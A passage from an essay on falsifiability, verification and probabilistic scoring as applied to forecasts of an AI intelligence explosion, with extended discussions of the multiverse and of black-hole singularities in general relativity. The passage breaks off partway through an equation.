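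Popper offered falsifiability as a way to distinguish science from non-science. As Carnap noted, Popper called certain unfalsifiable statements metaphysical but not meaningless. So showing that a forecast is unfalsifiable does not show that it is meaningless, let alone false.

Popper's criterion has the odd consequence that a claim can be falsifiable when its denial is not. Ayer illustrated this with abominable snowmen in his introduction to *Logical Positivism*. "There are no abominable snowmen" is falsifiable because someone might find one, but "there are abominable snowmen" is not, because the people who failed to find any might have looked in the wrong place. By the same reasoning, "there will never be an intelligence explosion" is falsifiable and "there will be one some day" is not. This doesn't mean the sceptic has better evidence, since someone who makes the opposite forecast may know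 exactly the same facts about AI.

Ayer added that people can disprove the existence of a snowman at a particular place and time. A forecaster can similarly make a prediction of an intelligence explosion disprovable by naming a date.

### Why the simple versions failed

In *Problems and Changes in the Empiricist Criterion of Meaning* (1950), Hempel surveyed the attempts to make these ideas precise. If a meaningful statement must follow logically from some finite set of observations, every law of nature is meaningless. If instead a finite set of observations must be able to refute it, "there is at least one unicorn" is meaningless. Both rules also exclude statements that mix "every" and "some", such as "for every substance there is a solvent", because proving this would require testing every substance, and refuting it would require trying every possible solvent on one of them.

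Both rules can also count a statement as meaningful but its denial as meaningless. If only verifiable statements are meaningful, "some swan is black" is true or false, but its denial, "no swan is black", is neither, because it can't be verified. That makes no sense, because if a statement is true or false, its denial must be too.

Popper avoided this objection by not making falsifiability a test of meaning. But he still has trouble with another of Hempel's examples, "All swans are white and the absolute is perfect." A black swan would refute this sentence, so it is falsifiable, although half of it has nothing to do with observation. In later remarks printed with the survey in *Logical Positivism*, Hempel dropped this objection to falsifiability as a criterion of meaning but kept it against falsifiability as a way to separate science from metaphysics. Forecasts can have the same defect. A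 forecast of higher test scores next year and a godlike intelligence eventually is falsifiable, but next year's scores can refute only the first half.

Ayer's weaker criterion turned out to be too weak. He had suggested that a statement is meaningful if, together with other assumptions, it yields a prediction that those assumptions do not yield alone. But "the absolute is perfect" passes this test if we add the assumption "if the absolute is perfect, this apple is red", because together they predict that the apple is red. Any other statement can pass with a similar assumption. In response, Ayer restricted which assumptions were allowed. The logician Alonzo Church then proved that, given three observation statements of which none implies another, any statement or its denial still passes.

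The criterion also fails its own test, because no observation could verify that only verifiable statements are meaningful, and the claim isn't true by logic alone. Ayer admitted that the criterion would appear to be false as a report of how people use the word "meaning", since people commonly call metaphysical statements meaningful. He concluded that the Vienna Circle had in effect adopted a convention, and Hempel called the criterion a proposal about language. Such a proposal can be worth adopting, but a critic cannot use it to prove that people who don't adopt it are talking nonsense.

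Falsification is also less simple than in the swan example. The physicist Pierre Duhem, and later the philosopher W. V. Quine, argued that scientists never test a hypothesis entirely on its own, a view now called the Duhem–Quine thesis. Hempel gave the example of the hypothesis that the agent of tuberculosis is rod-shaped. To predict that someone will see rods under a microscope, a scientist also has to make many assumptions about how microscopes work. If no rods appear, it follows only that the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is false.

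Astronomers have blamed a failed prediction on an assumption rather than the theory, correctly in one case and mistakenly in another. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, they suspected an unknown planet and found Neptune in 1846. Some of them also suspected an unknown planet when Mercury strayed from its predicted path, but there was none, and Newton's theory was at fault.

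A forecaster might likewise predict that AI systems will soon improve faster because they now do much of the research. The prediction assumes that the tests measure the relevant abilities, that chips remain available and that companies release their best systems. If progress does not speed up, the forecaster can say that one of these assumptions was false. That explanation may be right, as it was for Uranus, so it is worth testing separately, for example by counting the available chips. Such tests are much easier if the forecaster lists the assumptions beforehand. If the forecaster finds a new excuse after each failure, he or she gradually stops predicting anything.

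In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, the philosopher John Norton objects that evidence supports theories in ways too complicated for one simple rule to sort good proposals from bad. Hempel eventually reached a similar view about meaning. He thought that significance belongs to whole systems of statements rather than single sentences, and that philosophers should replace the sharp line with measures of degree, such as how much a system explains and predicts and how well the evidence supports it. Few philosophers now use either criterion as a pass-or-fail test, but the logic behind both is sound and matters for forecasts.

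### Four ways to write the forecast

Suppose a forecaster measures AI capability as METR does, by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The forecaster defines an intelligence explosion as a hundredfold increase in this length within twelve months, with records showing that AI systems did most of the research. Each of the following sentences might be taken for a forecast of an intelligence explosion. To "verify" or "falsify" a sentence here means to show that it is true or false with a finite number of accurate observations.

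| Forecast | Logical form | Can people verify it? | Can people falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will happen some day | There is a time at which it happens | Yes, once it happens | No |
| It will happen by the end of 2035 | There is a time before 2036 at which it happens | Yes | Yes, at the start of 2036 |
| Capability will pass every bound | For every bound, there is a time at which capability is above it | No | No |
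| Capability becomes infinite at date T | For every bound, capability is above it at T | No | Yes, with a finite reading at T |

The forecast that an intelligence explosion will happen some day has the same form as "there are abominable snowmen". One explosion would prove it, but no wait without one could refute it, because an explosion might still happen later. The encyclopedia article *Popper, Karl Raimund (1902–1994)* gives "there is (somewhere at some time) an X" as the kind of statement that falls outside empirical science on Popper's view. The forecast can still be well or badly supported, and Häggström's evidence from brains and chips, for example, bears on it.

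A deadline changes this. If someone measures capability once a month from October 2026 to the end of 2035, they will have about 110 readings, and either some of them will show the rise or none will. Carnap treated statements about a finite range of cases as no different in kind from combinations of single observations. But the forecast also needs a stated measure. If it says only that AI will "explode" by 2035, people can watch the same events and still disagree in 2036 about whether it did.

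"Capability will pass every bound" means that for every bound, there is some time at which capability passes it. Like Hempel's sentence about solvents, it combines "every" with "some". Nobody can check every bound, and capability that stays below a bound for a century may still pass it later. Carnap proved that observation can neither fully confirm nor fully refute statements of this mixed kind, but he did not conclude that observation is irrelevant to them. Each bound that capability passes gives the claim some support, and evidence of a physical limit would count against it.

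The claim is also weaker than it sounds, because growth without limit can be very slow and need not be explosive. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … eventually passes every bound, but it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. Other sums have a limit, such as 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which never passes 2. A finite record cannot show which kind of growth is occurring, because a sum could match the first one for a million terms and still have a limit if its later terms shrank fast enough.

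The claim that capability becomes infinite at date T is stronger and easier to refute. Like "all swans are white", it is a universal claim, because it means that capability at T exceeds 1,000 hours, a million hours, and every other finite number of hours. One accurate finite reading at T would refute it. In a hyperbolic model, capability passes every finite level before T, so the same reading would also refute the model, unless capability had suddenly collapsed.

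No measurement could prove that capability had become infinite. In Solomonoff's toy example, speed equals four divided by the number of years left, so one second before the end it is about 126 million times the starting speed. A rival model in which speed equals four divided by the years left plus one second would give nearly the same values until the last minutes, but its speed would peak at about 126 million times the starting speed instead of becoming infinite. Later sections discuss whether present measurements can distinguish such models.

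### An instrument with a ceiling

So far we have assumed that the forecaster has an instrument that can measure any finite capability, but no such instrument exists. Suppose a test measures task length correctly up to 16 hours, the length of METR's longest tasks, and reports anything longer as "over range". If the result at T is 12 hours, the forecast of infinite capability is false. If the result is "over range", the test can't distinguish infinite capability from 17 hours or 1,000 hours.

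The forecast is false whether the true value is 12 hours or 17, but the test can show this only at 12. A test with a higher ceiling would detect more false forecasts. With a ceiling of 1,600 hours, for example, a true value of 17 or 1,000 hours would refute the forecast, but 2,000 hours would still look the same as infinity. Since every instrument has some ceiling, people can test only whether capability reaches that ceiling by T. The prediction that it will is a finite claim with a date and a measure, like the forecast for 2035, and someone who does not believe in infinities could also make it.

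The ceiling can affect the forecast for 2035 as well. A hundredfold rise from 16 hours would bring the task length to 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks, and to confirm it someone would have to build tasks that long and time people doing them. Forecasters can avoid the problem by choosing a threshold within the range of an existing test, or by using a quantity that is easier to measure, such as how much computation a dollar buys. But the new quantity may have less to do with what they mean by an intelligence explosion.

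### Scoring a probability

Another difficulty is that most careful forecasters attach a probability to the event, and the outcome can contradict only a forecast of exactly 0 or 100 per cent. Suppose Anna says there is a 70 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion by the end of 2035. If none happens, she can point out that she allowed a 30 per cent chance of that, and if one does happen, it doesn't prove that 70 per cent was right.

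Physics also makes probabilistic claims, so being probabilistic cannot be enough to put a claim outside science. According to Carnap, Popper admitted that probability statements are neither verifiable nor falsifiable, but argued that scientists follow methodological rules that let them treat such statements as falsifiable and sometimes reject them. For example, a physicist who expects half of a large number of coins to land heads will reject that hypothesis if nearly all of them land tails, even though the hypothesis allowed that result.

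A likelihood ratio is more informative than a verdict of true or false. Suppose Ben gives the same explosion a 10 per cent chance. If it happens, the evidence favours Anna by 7 to 1, because she gave it seven times the probability that Ben did (0.7 / 0.1). If it does not happen, the evidence favours Ben by 3 to 1 (0.9 / 0.3), and someone who had thought each of them equally likely to have the right probability would then be 75 per cent confident in Ben's.

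One event usually says little about a forecaster, but a series of them can say much more. Suppose Anna gives each of ten unrelated events a 70 per cent chance and Ben gives each a 40 per cent chance. If seven of them happen, the likelihood ratio in Anna's favour is:

(0.7 / 0.4)⁷ × (0.3 / 0.6)³ ≈ 6.3

If only four happen, the same calculation favours Ben by about 6.8 to 1.

Forecasters can also be scored without comparing them with anyone. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a now widely used rule for scoring weather forecasts. Each forecast's error is the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the average of the squared errors, so lower is better. When seven of the ten events happen, Anna's score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21, and Ben's is (7 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.30.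 A person who says 50 per cent every time always scores 0.25, which is better than Ben's score.

Squaring the difference between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If you believe an event has probability p but announce q, your expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. If the rule used the absolute difference instead, someone who believed the probability was 70 per cent would expect a better score by announcing 100 per cent.

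An intelligence explosion would happen once, if at all, so forecasts of it can't be scored over many cases. People can instead score forecasts of smaller steps, such as when AI systems will complete tasks of a certain length. But AI milestones tend to arrive early or late together, so ten of them provide less evidence about a forecaster than ten unrelated events would. Ten correct forecasts that all result from one unexpected breakthrough are closer to one success than to ten. And if Anna and Ben give the same probability to every milestone and disagree only about the explosion, the likelihood ratio for each milestone is 1, so the milestones give no reason to prefer either person's forecast of the explosion.

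In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper argued that inductive reasoning cannot make a conclusion even probable, let alone certain. A Brier score does not rely on induction, because it only measures how far past probabilities were from what happened. But anyone who trusts a forecaster's next prediction because of a good score is using induction, which Popper thought nobody could justify.

### What forecasters assert

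Leading authors mostly avoid the claims about infinity and unlimited growth. Häggström said that all serious writers expect growth to level off, and anyone who expects this must reject both "capability will pass every bound" and "capability becomes infinite at date T".

Forecasters usually claim that an intelligence explosion will happen "some day" or "by a certain date", often with a condition or a rough probability attached. Good's forecast has no date, but he gave better than even odds that the machine it depends on would exist by the end of the twentieth century. Nobody built one, which does not strictly falsify his forecast but favours his critics. Someone who had given the machine a 10 per cent chance would have assigned a probability of 0.9 to its absence, at least 1.8 times Good's probability, which was below 0.5.

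Chalmers's deadline for machines far beyond the most intelligent human is counted from when machines first surpass that human, so his forecast cannot fail before then. After that, people can test it much as they can test the forecast for 2035, if they agree on what "far beyond" means and which events count as defeaters.

Vinge gave a range of 2005 to 2030 for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, but no probability. If he meant a 90 per cent chance of arrival in that period, and it has not arrived by the end of 2030, his Brier score will be 0.81, where the worst possible score is 1.

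Solomonoff forecast at least hundredfold growth over 11 years. Because the amount is finite and the period is set, people could check the forecast with an instrument that can measure growth that large.

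## Unobservable claims that follow from tested theories

Häggström argued that people can accept a claim nobody has tested directly if it follows from things they have tested. Somebody could, in principle, check each of his examples. The argument is harder to accept for claims that nobody can ever check, but physics includes some of those.

### Over the horizon

In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines that people launch a spaceship towards a distant supercluster of galaxies at nearly the speed of light. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, light that sets out towards us from beyond a certain distance, called the cosmological horizon, never arrives. By the time the travellers have set up a colony, they are past this horizon, and no message they send can reach us. Yudkowsky asks whether the spaceship still exists or stopped existing on the way.

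Yudkowsky thinks the ship still exists after it crosses the horizon. He gives the same answer about a photon sent into empty space, the main example in his essay. He believes the laws of physics because they are the simplest ones that fit a huge number of observations, and those laws imply that objects do not just vanish, so he does not treat the ship's existence as a separate guess. He calls this belief in the "implied invisible". Someone who thinks the ship disappears at the horizon, or that a monster eats it there, has to add an event or a law that no observation supports. Yudkowsky calls that belief in the "additional invisible".

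He measures a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would simulate it. A program for a billion galaxies need not be longer than a program for one, because the same equations apply to all of them. But a rule that deletes objects at the horizon makes the program longer, and each extra bit halves the theory's prior probability. A 20-bit rule would make that prior probability about a million times lower.

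One reader objected that nobody can cite conservation of energy to rule out an exception, because physicists discovered the law by experiment and it would be false if energy vanished somewhere. The reader is right that no experiment excludes an exception beyond the horizon, but one would be very odd. Another reader asked whether the travellers should worry that the Earth will cease to exist during their journey. The Earth crosses their horizon just as they cross ours, and neither side notices anything special. A law that destroyed whatever crossed our horizon would therefore have to single out our place in the universe.

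### Beliefs that pay rent

Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* (2007) seems to conflict with this. In it, he advises readers to ask which experiences a belief predicts or, better still, which ones it rules out, and to "evict it" if it stops doing either. That advice seems to apply to the belief that the spaceship survives, because nobody on Earth will ever notice the difference.

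The same essay does allow beliefs about unseen things, as long as they help to predict seen ones. If you drop a bowling ball from a tall building and want to predict when you will hear the crash, you need to believe that gravity accelerates the ball at 9.8 metres per second per second and that the building is about 120 metres high. Neither belief describes an experience, but together they predict a crash after about five seconds. By contrast, the belief that a substance called phlogiston caused fire predicted nothing, because people always fitted it to the fire afterwards. The laws that imply the spaceship's survival make many successful predictions, so the belief in its survival doesn't need to make any of its own.

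This explains why the belief is reasonable, but not what gives it meaning. Yudkowsky addressed this in *No Logical Positivist I* (2008), a criticism of the verification criterion. His example was the claim that a chocolate cake briefly formed inside the Sun. He considers the claim false but meaningful, even though nobody could ever detect such a cake. We understand it because we know from experience what suns and cakes are and what it is for one thing to be inside another. In *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), he added that we can refer to the lost spaceship by tracing causes. We saw the shipyard, the shipyard produced the ship, and we know from other cases that objects persist.

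In *Seq Rerun No Logical Positivist I*, a later discussion of the essay, some readers replied that he had attacked a crude version of positivism and that even Ayer would not have called the cake claim meaningless. They are probably right, since Schlick and Ayer required only that a claim be verifiable in principle. The claim is also like the one about the lost spaceship, because we can use a tested model of the Sun to estimate how likely a cake is to form there.

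### Realists and empiricists

Philosophers of science have had a similar debate about electrons. Scientific realists hold that when a theory about unobservable things is very successful, we have good reason to believe that those things exist and are roughly as the theory describes. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true.

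In *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962), Grover Maxwell argued that no sharp line separates the observable from the unobservable. People can look at things through empty space, a window, spectacles, binoculars, a weak microscope or a powerful one, with no obvious point in the series where they stop observing and start inferring. Maxwell concluded that where we draw the line depends on our eyes and instruments and has no bearing on what exists.

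Bas van Fraassen accepted that the line between observable and unobservable is vague but thought it still mattered, just as some men are clearly bald even though nobody can say how many hairs make the difference. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he defended what he named constructive empiricism, the view that science aims at theories that are right about everything observable, and that a scientist can accept a theory without believing what it says about what can't be observed. He replied to Putnam that scientists discard theories that fail, so it is no miracle that the ones they still use are successful.

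Van Fraassen took statements about electrons literally, as true or false, and so did not return to the verification criterion. He denied only that accepting the theory requires believing them. Constructive empiricists therefore agree with realists that such statements have meaning, but disagree about whether to believe them.

Van Fraassen called something "observable" if people could see it with the naked eye from the right place. The moons of Jupiter count, because an astronaut could go and look at them, and so do dinosaurs. The lost spaceship also counts, since the people aboard can see it, but a constructive empiricist can suspend judgement about the photon even while it is still on Earth. Much of an intelligence explosion would also be observable in this sense, including programs finishing tasks and factories producing chips. Someone can therefore doubt that electrons exist without having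 any special reason to doubt the forecast.

### The multiverse

Physicists disagree about a real case that resembles the spaceship. Some cosmologists think there are regions far beyond our horizon where particles have different masses or forces have different strengths. They call the whole collection of regions the multiverse. Nobody can observe these regions directly.

In *Defend the integrity of physics*, the cosmologists Ellis and Silk (2014) objected to physicists who would excuse a sufficiently elegant theory from experimental tests. They said that a theory is not scientific if no evidence would persuade its supporters to abandon it. They pointed out that elegant ideas, such as Lord Kelvin's theory that atoms are vortices, have misled physicists before. Peter Woit, a critic of string theory, said in Nautilus' *Is It Time to Embrace Unverified Theories* that a theory can fail by predicting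 something wrong or by becoming an empty idea that predicts nothing. He thinks the multiverse has failed in the second way.

The physicist Sean Carroll had already called falsifiability a "blunt instrument". Carroll (2018), in *Beyond Falsifiability*, distinguished five degrees of it:

| What tests are there? | Carroll's example |
|---|---|
| No conceivable result would contradict the theory | Psychoanalysis, as Popper saw it |
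| People can imagine a test but can never do it | The multiverse in general |
| Physics allows a test, but it is hopelessly impractical | A test that needs a particle accelerator the size of our galaxy |
| Tests can rule out only some versions of the theory | Dark energy whose density changes very slowly |
| A practical test could refute the theory | General relativity |

Carroll thinks that only the theories in the top row contain no claims about the world. Any of the others might be true, and he sees no use in dividing them into science and non-science. Some versions of the multiverse belong in the fourth row. If other regions formed as bubbles and collided with ours, the collisions could have left circular marks in the radiation from the early universe. Astronomers have looked for such marks and used the results to set limits on how often bubbles could form.

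He also argues that people can have indirect evidence for a multiverse. Empty space seems to contain a little energy, which physicists describe with a number called the cosmological constant. According to Ellis and Silk, it is 120 orders of magnitude smaller than quantum field theory predicts. Before 1998, many physicists expected to find a mechanism that made it exactly zero. Steven Weinberg had argued in 1987 that in a multiverse it should be small but not zero. If it varied from region to region, observers could exist only where it was small enough for galaxies to form, but nothing would make it exactly zero there. In 1998, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which a small positive value explains most easily.

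Some invented numbers show how this could count as evidence. Suppose a physicist in 1997 gives a 60 per cent chance to a mechanism that makes the constant zero, 30 per cent to a mechanism that makes it small, and 10 per cent to a multiverse. Suppose also that the chance of the 1998 result is 0 with the zero mechanism, 20 per cent with the other mechanism and 40 per cent in a multiverse. After the discovery, the probability of the multiverse is:

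(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.4

It has risen from 10 to 40 per cent, although nobody has seen another region.

The weak point in this calculation is the 40 per cent chance it gives the result in a multiverse. Ellis and Silk object that supporters could have given the same explanation whatever astronomers had found, because every combination of values exists somewhere. If a multiverse made the observed value only 2 per cent likely, the discovery would reduce the multiverse's probability to about 3 per cent. Carroll replies that some values may be much more common than others, even in an infinite multiverse. But cosmologists have not settled how to calculate how common each value is (the measure problem), so nobody can yet say with confidence how strongly the 1998 result favours a multiverse.

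The other argument for a multiverse has the same form as Yudkowsky's argument about the spaceship. *Testing the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics with Cosmology* (2014) describes the multiverse as a prediction of theories that are falsifiable in principle, not as a theory in its own right. Carroll's examples are inflation, the idea that the early universe expanded extremely fast, and string theory, which describes particles as tiny strings. He says anyone who finds both of them likely should find a multiverse likely too. Ellis and Silk answer that nobody has verified string theory. The spaceship's survival, by contrast, follows from laws that have passed a vast number of tests. Carroll thinks physicists a century from now might still give the multiverse a probability anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8.

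### How much support a theory passes on

Evidence for a theory does not automatically support everything the theory implies. Philosophers call one form of this the problem of irrelevant conjunction. Suppose a theory T implies an observation E, so that P(E | T) = 1, and someone then makes the observation. By Bayes' theorem:

P(T | E) = P(T) / P(E)

Now add any claim X to the theory, such as that Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on his head when he died. The combination "T and X" also implies E, so:

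P(T and X | E) = P(T and X) / P(E)

The observation multiplies the probabilities of T and of "T and X" by the same factor, 1 / P(E). If P(T) is 0.2, P(E) is 0.25 and P(X) is 0.5, the probability of T rises from 0.2 to 0.8. If X has nothing to do with T or E, the probability of "T and X" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, but the probability of X stays at 0.5. The observation therefore strongly supports the combination without supporting the claim about Caesar, even though the combination implies that claim.

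Carroll gives an example in which the idle part of a theory is harder to spot than the claim about Caesar's hair. He compares general relativity with a version that adds that gravity will become repulsive in 2100. The two theories imply exactly the same observations up to now, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and the evidence physicists have collected has not changed their relative odds. Physicists reject the second theory because it is needlessly complicated, which means they gave it a very low probability from the start. The belief that the spaceship survives depends on the same kind of judgement, since the theory that it vanishes also fits every observation.

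A theory can still pass on a good deal of support. If C is a consequence that follows from T with some probability, then:

P(C | E) ≥ P(C | T and E) × P(T | E)

If the laws of physics are 99 per cent certain and they imply that the ship survives, its survival is at least 99 per cent certain. A physicist who sees a 50 per cent chance that inflation and string theory are both true, and thinks they would make a multiverse 80 per cent likely, has to give the multiverse at least a 40 per cent chance. For someone who gives the two theories only a 5 per cent chance, the minimum is 4 per cent, which is weak support for a multiverse.

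The inference also works in reverse. *One Man's Modus Ponens* discusses how people often reject a premise because of what it implies. A theory cannot be more probable than anything it strictly implies, so someone who is sure that AI capability will never be infinite must be at least as sure that any model in which it becomes infinite is wrong somewhere. Solomonoff reasoned this way about his own equations.

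### From the spaceship to the forecast

It is reasonable to extend a tested theory to an untested case when the same mechanism should operate in both the tested and untested cases, the theory has passed several independent tests, and no rival with a similar starting probability fits the evidence equally well. The spaceship example meets all three conditions, but forecasts of an intelligence explosion meet them only partly.

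Nothing about the ship changes when it crosses the horizon, so the laws that governed it before should govern it afterwards. But AI research would change considerably if machines took it over. A forecaster can argue that the mechanism would stay the same, because research turns thought and experiments into better AI no matter who does the thinking. That is plausible for part of the process, since machines would also need chips and have to wait for experiments to finish. But people can't copy a good researcher a thousand times overnight, so the history of human research gives little idea of how much a thousand copies would add, or whether they would explore different ideas or all have the same one.

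The laws behind the spaceship claim have also passed very different tests. Physicists have checked conservation of energy with falling weights, chemical reactions and radioactive decay, and it could have failed any of these. A growth model that fits a hundred measurements of AI progress has not passed a hundred independent tests, because the measurements come from one industry over a few years in which its spending was also rising. A single mistake about the cause of that progress could affect all of them. Häggström's evidence from brains, chips and human biases is more varied, but it does not measure how fast machines would improve other machines.

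The comparison with the spaceship is least favourable on the third condition. A theory in which the ship vanishes needs a strange extra law. The main rival to an intelligence explosion is that each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so progress slows down or stays steady. This is not a strange idea, and Thorstad's figures show that something like it happened in chip research. A growth curve with a ceiling may need one more parameter than a curve without one, but this small difference in simplicity hardly matters when everyone expects a ceiling somewhere. The two curves can also fit the same data equally well for a long time before they diverge.

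The three claims called an intelligence explosion all go beyond what people have measured, but some go further than others. If people have already measured a smaller speed-up, the claim that AI will make research twice as fast goes only a little further. The claim of a tenfold speed-up goes well past that, and the claim that machines will far surpass people goes further still. The infinity claim goes furthest, because it requires a growth model to hold without limit.

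People may eventually see whether an intelligence explosion happens, whereas they can never see what happens to the lost spaceship. This doesn't make the forecast more probable today, but it means people may not have to rely on the deduction forever. Carroll's example of dark energy suggests what would happen in the meantime. If the density of dark energy changes slowly enough, no instrument will ever detect the change, but physicists can keep lowering the upper limit on the rate, and they gradually lose interest as the range of possible rates shrinks. People could similarly rule out early dates and large speed-ups, although a forecaster can always name a later date or a smaller effect.

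They could also observe the mechanism before any explosion, because machines are likely to take over research one part at a time. But measurements from a period when people still do part of the work could show a modest speed-up even if research would go enormously faster once machines did all of it. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people did the other 10 per cent at their old pace, research would go only ten times faster. If people still did half the work, it would go only twice as fast.

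## Singularities in general relativity

Solomonoff took the infinities in his equations as a sign that the equations were breaking down. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, also produces infinities when it describes black holes, and physicists have had to decide whether these mean that the theory is breaking down. They agree that one of the infinities comes only from badly chosen coordinates, but they still disagree about how to interpret another, even though the theory has passed many severe tests.

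### Two infinities in one formula

In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published the first exact solution of Einstein's equations, which describes the empty space around a ball of mass M that does not rotate. It takes the form of a metric, a formula that gives the interval ds between two neighbouring events from the differences in their coordinates. In units that express mass as a length, so that the Sun's mass is about 1.5 kilometres, the metric is:

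ds² = −(1 − 2M/r) dt² + dr² / (1 − 2M/r) + r² dΩ²

Here t is the time on a distant clock, r measures the size of a sphere around the centre, and dΩ is a small angle. The formula fails at r = 2M, where the second term divides by zero, and at r = 0, where 2M/r is infinite. For the Sun, r = 2M is 3 kilometres from the centre, where the formula does not apply because that space is full of matter. The infinities matter only for a body that has collapsed to within r = 2M and become a black hole.

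The trouble at r = 2M disappears if we replace t with a new time coordinate, T = t + 2M ln|r/2M − 1|. The same metric then becomes:

ds² = −(1 − 2M/r) dT² + (4M/r) dT dr + (1 + 2M/r) dr² + r² dΩ²

When there is no rotation, the coordinates that Brook and Stevens (2025) use for a rotating black hole in *Penrose's singularity theorem and the Kerr space-time* give a metric whose first three coefficients at r = 2M are 0, 2 and 2, so none is infinite. The infinity came from the earlier time coordinate t, which goes to infinity at r = 2M even for a traveller whose own watch shows a finite time there. The surface is real and important because it is the event horizon, from inside which nothing can return. But the infinity there is a coordinate singularity, which disappears in other coordinates, just as a perfect insulator's infinite resistance becomes zero when expressed as conductance.

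Someone might hope to remove the infinity at r = 0 in the same way. To find out whether this is possible, physicists calculate quantities that have the same value in all coordinates. One of them, the Kretschmann scalar, measures the strength of the curvature of spacetime:

K = 48M² / r⁶

At the horizon, K is 3/(4M⁴), which is finite and is smaller for heavier black holes. Each time r halves, K grows 64-fold, so it increases without bound as r approaches zero. No change of coordinates can remove this divergence, because K does not depend on the coordinates. *The relationship between spacetime singularities and regions at infinity* (2026) confirms that every point of the boundary at r = 0 is still a curvature singularity in coordinates that pass smoothly through the horizon.

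Schwarzschild's solution for a black hole describes empty space, so the density in it is zero everywhere. The common claim that the density at the centre is infinite comes from models of collapsing matter, such as the spherical dust cloud that Robert Oppenheimer and Hartland Snyder studied in 1939. Even in these models, the density is finite at every event. It rises past every finite value, and the model has no events after that.

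### What Penrose proved

Oppenheimer and Snyder's cloud was perfectly spherical, so all the dust fell towards a single point. Physicists could therefore suspect that the slightest irregularity would make the dust miss and prevent the singularity. In 1965 Roger Penrose proved a theorem that does not need any such symmetry. It has three assumptions, which Romero (2026), in *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness*, states in full:

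- Gravity focuses light and never spreads it, which holds if energy is never negative.
- Space does not close up on itself like the surface of a ball, and its state at one time determines the past and the future.
- There is a trapped surface, meaning a closed surface from which even the light sent outwards converges.

Penrose proved that at least one light ray must then come to an end after a finite distance, with no way to continue it within the spacetime. (The distance along a light ray is a special measure, called the affine parameter, because the ordinary interval along it is zero.)

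The proof begins with a bundle of light rays that leave the trapped surface. Let θ be the fractional rate at which the bundle's cross-section grows with distance λ. Because the rays converge, θ starts at some negative value −θ₀. The first assumption gives:

dθ/dλ ≤ −θ²/2

θ therefore reaches minus infinity by λ = 2/θ₀ at the latest. Hyperbolic growth comes from the same kind of equation, in which a quantity changes in proportion to its own square. Here the infinity means only that neighbouring rays cross, as sunlight does at the focus of a magnifying glass. But if every ray continued as far as its focus, the boundary of the region that light from the surface can reach would close up. The second assumption rules that out, so at least one ray must end before it reaches its focus.

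The proof does not show what stops the ray. According to *The Classical Singularity Theorems and their Quantum Loopholes*, physicists suspect infinite curvature, as in the spherical case, but nobody has proved it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) states more generally that no known kind of pathological curvature is necessary or sufficient for a path to end.

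Brook and Stevens give an example in which a light ray ends where the curvature is finite. It uses Roy Kerr's 1963 solution for a rotating black hole, which has an outer and an inner horizon at r = M ± √(M² − a²), where a measures the spin. For M = 1 and a = ½, the horizons are at about 1.87 and 0.13. A model that includes only the region outside the inner horizon satisfies all of Penrose's assumptions. Brook and Stevens traced a falling light ray on a computer and found that it reached the inner horizon after a finite distance, so in that model it ends there. Yet K is finite at that point, and the ray continues smoothly if the model is extended inwards. Any extension breaks Penrose's second assumption, so his theorem no longer applies, although the standard extension does contain a curvature singularity farther in.

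Physicists usually exclude such cases by calling a spacetime singular only if it cannot be extended. They also measure the length of a path in a way that does not depend on how events are labelled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Big Bang, which is at time zero on the usual scale but would be at minus infinity if cosmologists used the logarithm of time. Relabelling would not change the roughly 14 billion years that an ordinary clock would have measured since the Big Bang.

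If a singularity were an infinite density, the theory would predict a value that some instrument ought to read, whereas a path that ends gives no predicted reading because the model does not describe anything after the end. Romero concludes that Penrose proved that models are incomplete, not that things called singularities exist. He is right that a singularity is not an object at some place, but this does not settle whether the theory is wrong there, since a falling particle's history might really end without anything being at the end.

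### Kerr's objection

Kerr (2023), in *Do Black Holes have Singularities?*, went further and denied that anyone has proved that black holes formed from real bodies contain singularities. He accused Penrose and Stephen Hawking of decreeing that light rays of finite length must end in singularities when they could not prove it. His counterexamples are rays in his own solution that have finite length and approach a horizon ever more closely without ending in a singularity. He has long doubted the singularity, and recalls in the same paper that after a conference in November 1963 he and Ray Sachs tried to replace the ring-shaped singularity in his solution with an ordinary interior.

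Bergamaschi (2025), in *"Do Black Holes have Singularities?", by R. P. Kerr*, replied that the counterexamples depend on a bad coordinate system and so show nothing fundamental about spacetime. A ray can seem to approach a horizon forever in one set of coordinates and cross it in another, as in Schwarzschild's case. Bergamaschi still thought that Kerr raised an important point about interpretation. Brook and Stevens agree with Kerr that a ray of finite length may show only that the model can be extended, but they uphold Penrose's theorem, which does not involve infinite curvature. Kerr's argument therefore counts against a common reading of the theorem but not the theorem itself, and it gives no positive evidence that real black holes lack singularities.

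### Does the theory fail there?

*Four Attitudes Towards Singularities* (Crowther and De Haro, 2021) sorts physicists' views by what they expect to happen to a singularity as theories improve. Some expect to remove it without quantum theory, and others expect a quantum theory of gravity to remove it. A third group sees good reasons to keep it, and a fourth thinks it has no significance. The same physicist can take different attitudes to different singularities.

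Those who expect to remove it usually think that general relativity fails near the singularity. Physicists already take this view of other theories, and nobody believes, for example, that the infinite gravity of a point particle in Newton's theory is real. Crowther and De Haro add a more specific argument. Physicists can derive Einstein's equations from an expression that contains the curvature R. Nothing forbids further terms:

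R + αℓ²R² + …

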